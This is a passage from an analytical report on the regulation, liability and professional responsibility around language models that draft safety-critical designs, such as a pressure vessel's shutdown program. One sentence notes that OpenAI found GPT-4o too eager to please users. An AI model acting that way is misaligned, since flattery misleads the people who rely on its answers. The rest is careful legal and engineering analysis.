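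The adopted aviation rules do not single out generative models. In a circular, the FAA, the US regulator, recognises DO-178C and DO-330 as an acceptable but not mandatory way to show that airborne software complies with the regulations. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is the European Union's counterpart. Both apply the general rule that a team must either verify a tool's output or qualify the tool. JDA Solutions, a consultancy, finds no FAA rule or circular on AI-based aircraft design in *BWB and AI* (2026), its commentary on an aircraft developed with AI's help. It expects the FAA to treat the output like any other final design data, which must meet existing safety requirements.

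The newer European documents are still proposals, and most concern AI that runs in aviation systems:

- In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover machine learning from data and leave generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.
- In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which adds other techniques and more advanced automation. Comments closed in August.
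- AI tools have a workstream of their own, planned for 2024 to 2027, as Waller shows in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

EASA's clearest statement on tools is in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA (2026) said that AI-based tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". Where safety work depends on an output that nobody has verified this way, EASA wants the tool qualified, with more effort for higher risks. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. The paper is not a rule, but it suggests that EASA intends to treat AI tools much as DO-178C treats other tools.

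Standards bodies are working on more specific guidance. ELISA (2026) reports that the draft of ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. A joint aerospace standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is due at the end of 2026, but it mainly covers AI inside aeronautical products.

Some specialists doubt that code written by a language model can meet the existing standards. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, gives "no" as the quick answer for IEC 61508, DO-178C and ISO 26262. Ladkin points out that the software part of IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements, and that nobody would believe a model's assurance that it had met them. This is a strong objection to handing the whole process to a model, but a much weaker one when a team uses a model for a first draft and produces the evidence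 itself, because the standards already allow unqualified tools to be used in this way.

### Whether checking can keep up

In principle, a tool does not need to be qualified if its output is verified, and EASA and the Forum for Aeronautical Software both accept this. The main objection is that, in practice, a model can produce designs faster than people can verify them.

Suppose an engineer needs two hours to check one piece of shutdown logic thoroughly, and so can check 20 pieces in a 40-hour week. If a model delivers 200 pieces a week, the engineer has only 12 minutes for each. If the team classified the model as TCL1 because of the two-hour check, that classification no longer holds, even though neither the model nor the prompt has changed. A team can guard against this by writing the required checks into the classification and limiting the number of pieces the model delivers to what its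 engineers can verify.

Frequent changes add to verification work even without AI. Umer compared two aerospace projects, one of which developed its software in short, repeated cycles. That project needed 76% less total effort per requirement, but more effort for verification because the team repeated activities in every cycle. A model that rewrites its code after each comment could cause the same problem.

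The objection is weakest where a program can check the drafts. A proof checker or simulator can examine 200 drafts almost as easily as 20, provided that someone has validated the tool and the properties it tests. The objection is strongest for work that only people can judge, such as hazard lists. Someone would have to read all 200 lists carefully, and might still miss what they omit.

Thomas and Wagner help to separate these cases by comparing the safeguards for language models with those for traditional engineering automation. Their three criteria are impact, observability and autonomy. Impact corresponds roughly to tool impact in ISO 26262, and observability to error detection. Autonomy has no direct counterpart, but an agent that changes ten files before anyone reviews them gives engineers fewer chances to notice a mistake. Thomas and Wagner conclude that models can bring substantial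 benefits but are a significant source of development risk without suitable safeguards. They warn against both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection.

Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, applied STPA to the models themselves and found risks both in how the models behave and in how engineers interact with them. They propose validation practices and training for engineers, but say more research is needed to show whether these work in real projects.

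## Who is answerable for the design

Suppose that a power cut clears the memory of the vessel's controller, the valve reopens, and the returning pressure injures a maintenance worker. A language model wrote the faulty program, but it can't lose a licence or pay compensation. A licensing board would ask how the engineer who signed the design had controlled the work. Under new European rules, the company that sold the vessel would owe the worker compensation even if everyone involved had been careful. It is much less clear when the model's provider is answerable for a design.

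### The engineer's seal

American engineers certify plans with a personal seal, and may do so only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), an ethics opinion from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, applies this rule to an experienced environmental engineer who used AI software to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions, and the plans lacked safety features that local regulations required.

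NSPE's ethics board found nothing wrong with using a drafting tool, but held that Engineer A acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of its output. NSPE defines responsible charge as active involvement from conception to completion, and specifically excludes engineers who only review documents that others have finished. An engineer who only gives a coding agent a specification and reviews the finished shutdown program might therefore not meet this definition, even if the review is careful.

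In its opinion, the board applied the definition less strictly than the wording suggests. It accepted that the report had stayed under Engineer A's direction, although software wrote the first draft and Engineer A checked it afterwards. The board compared the proper use of AI to supervising an intern, with the engineer setting guidelines and constraints, challenging the recommendations, and accepting the result only after understanding it.

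The board also criticised Engineer A for entering the client's data into an open AI tool without permission. An engineer could make the same mistake by pasting a plant's piping diagram into a public chatbot. The board found that engineers have no general duty to tell clients they used AI unless the contract requires it, though it favoured telling them when AI plays a large part.

This is an ethics opinion about an unnamed engineer, not a disciplinary ruling or a court judgment. The opinion and the two sets of American guidance described next all extend older professional rules to a new tool, and none of them cites a real disciplinary case, claim or accident involving a model-made design.

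### Competence, checks and records

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) says in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* that licensees must keep direct control of the work, oversee all the data that go into the model, and be able to reproduce its output without AI. They should not use AI on a project for which they lack established competence. NSPE's board had considered the similar problem of engineers using software for work outside their competence in an earlier opinion, about a CD-ROM whose advertisement told engineers who had never designed a highway to just click on "Highways".

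Under the North Carolina test, the vessel's engineer would have to be able to calculate the wall's buckling pressure and write the shutdown logic without the model. The test suits work of this size, but it is much less suited to the machine-written proofs for software libraries, because nobody could reproduce 600,000 lines by hand. An engineer can understand the property such a proof establishes and check the proof with an independent program, but the guidelines, read literally, seem to treat that as insufficient.

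*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, passes on a position statement by NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards. NCEES wants engineers to check a model's output independently before they use it, and to document their methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho board reports a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to produce plans and technical analyses. It considers the statement prudent guidance but has not adopted it as law or rule.

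Ethics training slides from North Carolina's transport department, NCDOT (2026), state that engineers bear the burden of demonstrating responsible charge, so records matter. An engineer who spent two days testing the vessel's logic but kept no results would struggle to do so.

Professional bodies elsewhere take the same basic view. APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from Alberta's regulator, tells engineers that their ethical and professional obligations continue when they use AI. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) says that engineers remain responsible for the final decision and that AI-assisted work must meet the same safety standards as any other. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors notes that the state's engineering law does not directly ban AI software.

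### The employer

An engineer's duty to check a design has little effect if the employer leaves no time for it. The employer chooses the tools, sets the deadlines and decides whether a second engineer reviews the work. Engineer A's difficulties began when the mentor who used to review the drafts retired and nobody took over the reviews.

*Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024), published by ACEC, the association of American engineering firms, calls for employees to obtain any required permission before using AI. It suggests that firms adopting a formal AI policy may want their board of directors to authorise it. For safety-related design, such a policy could set the minimum review time for each type of work and name the people who may change a shared system prompt. If a firm allows an engineer only 12 minutes for a two-hour check, it has caused an inadequate review that the engineer's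 seal will not correct.

### Liability without fault in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares a software maker with a kettle manufacturer, who is liable for harm from a defective kettle even when not at fault.

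The worker would have to prove that the product was defective, that the worker suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose, such as a shutdown that reopens the valve by itself.

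The directive makes this easier to prove. Once the worker has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the worker need only show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

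Having been careful is not a defence. The closest defence requires the manufacturer to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It would fail here, because a power-cut test with the memory cleared would have exposed the fault. Some countries do not allow this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national legislation by the law firm Reed Smith.

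The manufacturer is usually the company that sells the vessel, but it can also be a company that builds one for its own plant. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back into service also counts as a manufacturer. If a plant owner has a model rewrite the shutdown logic years later and the change creates a new hazard, the owner could take over the manufacturer's liability for the vessel.

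The directive covers injury to people, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. The injured worker could claim, but the plant owner could not use the directive to recover the cost of wrecked machinery. The directive's coverage of design work sold separately is also limited. A file that directs a cutting machine to make the vessel's wall is a product, but a calculation for an engineer to read does not obviously fit the definition. National rules on contracts and negligence still apply alongside the directive, and the care that people took can matter under those rules.

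Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several are late. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Germany's parliament passed its law in early October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and it covers software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not submitted a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. A directive normally applies to private companies through national law, so a worker injured in a late country may at first have to rely on older rules.

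North Carolina's licensing rules differ from the European directive in that they concern the engineer's work rather than the product. If an engineer follows all the guidelines and a rare fault still injures someone, the licensing board would have little reason to discipline the engineer, but the manufacturer would normally have to pay under the directive. An engineer who seals a sound program without reading it has broken the North Carolina rule, but nobody has a claim under the directive. Licensing and compensation serve different purposes, and American courts also hear injury claims. A firm that works on both continents has to meet both sets of requirements.

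### The model's provider

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* leaves responsibility with the people who use its models. A qualified person must review high-risk recommendations, in areas such as law, medicine and finance, before anyone relies on them. That person "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of what is delivered or decided". A 2025 update limited the high-risk requirements to outputs aimed at consumers. The current policy, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, has no such general limit and applies the requirements to anyone who uses the models in these ways.

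The policy also says that when a model controls physical equipment, operating limits, including those on temperature and pressure, "must be enforced by the equipment or a controller independent of model output". This rule concerns running a plant, not drafting a design, but the two can overlap. If Claude wrote the shutdown program and also adjusts the vessel's pressure during operation, the controller runs without the model, but its program began as model output. One misunderstanding about the sensors could affect both the pressure adjustments and the shutdown program. The safer reading is that people should independently specify and verify the program that enforces the limit.

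The Product Liability Directive bars contracts from limiting liability to an injured person, so a provider's terms cannot take away that person's rights under it. Whether the provider is liable at all is harder to settle. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites a recital that treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, so a provider can clearly be liable for a defect in its own model. But the vessel contains only a program that the model drafted, and the directive's articles do not mention the output of design tools. The injured worker would have to argue that the model was defective because it wrote unsafe code, or that the provider in effect manufactured the program.

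The first argument is hard to make if the provider has told users to expect mistakes and check for them, since courts consider how a product is presented and what its instructions say. The second may face a defence available to component makers, who are not liable if the vessel manufacturer's design or instructions caused the defect. If a court did treat the provider as a component maker, a system prompt that never mentioned restarts could support this defence by suggesting that the manufacturer's instructions were to blame.

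This uncertainty may not matter much to the worker, because a third party's contribution to the accident does not reduce what the vessel's manufacturer owes. It matters to the manufacturer, because under the directive it can recover money only from another company that is also liable. No court has yet decided the point, since the directive does not cover products sold before 9 December 2026.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough.

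### The regulator: the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include some that serve as safety components in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, ties a safety function to whether the provider intended the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualify, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A model used only for drafting does not seem to be high-risk, because it is not a component of the vessel, and the finished shutdown program is ordinary fixed code, not an AI system.

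The Machinery Regulation requires machines such as presses and robot cells to meet health and safety rules before they go on sale. The manufacturer has to meet these rules whether an engineer or a model wrote the control program. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the July amendment also moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into this regulation. The European Commission still has to write those requirements.

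These are the dates as they now stand:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in its Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products under the EU laws in its Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

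For a team that uses a model only to draft designs, the first two dates matter most. The rules tied to those dates also interact, because a machine that fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement can be presumed defective in a claim for compensation.

### Records that make a design traceable

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors asks for comprehensive records of data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and validation procedures. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, list what documentation of a system prompt should contain: its versions, a log of changes and the reasons for them, the settings in use, the people involved in approvals, and test results. For the vessel, a file that meets both sets of demands might look like this:

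| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The specification and hazard analysis, with their authors |
| Prompt | The system prompt, every message and attached document, and a log of changes with reasons |
| Model | The dated version, its settings and the tools it could call |
| Output | Each draft exactly as the model produced it, including rejected ones |
| Changes | Every later edit, who made it and why |
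| Verification | Test inputs, expected results and who set them, actual results, proofs, and the controller used |
| Release | The approving engineer and the serial numbers of the vessels that received the program |

After the accident, the manufacturer could use this file to trace its cause. The verification record might show that the power-cut test had passed, but on a controller that keeps its memory. The output record would show that `tripped` started as false in the model's first draft and that nobody changed it. The release record would then identify the other vessels with the same program, so that the manufacturer could correct them before the next power cut. Correcting them also matters legally, because a manufacturer that can still update its software remains liable for defects caused by missing safety updates.

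Recording the prompt and model version is no substitute for keeping the output, because running the same prompt again may produce a different program. The engineer also cannot always record every instruction the model received. Neumann and colleagues point out that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and can change them at short notice. An engineer who drafts shutdown logic in a consumer chat app may therefore be adding instructions to a hidden prompt that changes from week to week.

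A claim under the directive can begin up to ten years after the vessel went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. For a vessel sold in January 2027, those limits fall in January 2037 and January 2052. The supplier will probably have retired the model long before either date, so the file has to make sense without it. Unsorted chat logs would be a poor record, because courts can order a manufacturer to present evidence in an easily understandable form. Reed Smith advises companies to find out now how quickly they could collect and explain their design and test records.

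### Whether a careful prompt shows due care

It is reasonable to treat a careful prompt as limited evidence of care. NSPE's board expects an engineer to give an AI tool guidelines and constraints, and the twelve rules for the vessel provide them. Their wording shows that the author had thought about lost signals and resets before drafting began. Dated versions would also show that the author wrote the rules before the accident.

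But the prompt covers only the start of what the board expects, and doesn't show that anyone challenged or understood the result. Neumann and colleagues warn that judging AI systems by their prompts leads to "certification of intent rather than performance". Their example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI found too eager to please users. OpenAI changed the system prompt, but the model still needed further adjustment.

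Measured results can make a prompt better evidence that a team took care. In the crash experiments with backend software, asking for crash safety made the hosted models' programs much safer, but about one in 17 was still unsafe, even in the more forgiving database mode. A team with similar figures for its own task could use them to show that its prompt was a sensible precaution, but they would also show that the team knew it needed to test each program.

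A detailed prompt can count against its author. A team might put the rule "A restart must never cancel a shutdown" in the system prompt but never cut the power during testing. If a restart later cancels a shutdown, the team cannot argue that the fault was unforeseeable, because the rule shows that somebody had foreseen it. In a negligence claim, an engineer with a vague prompt and complete test results would probably be in a stronger position than one with an excellent prompt and no tests.

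Under the Product Liability Directive, the court would ask whether the vessel was safe, so the quality of the prompt would not help the vessel's manufacturer. The prompt could still help explain how the fault arose. The test results would help the manufacturer more, because they are evidence about the program that went into the vessel.
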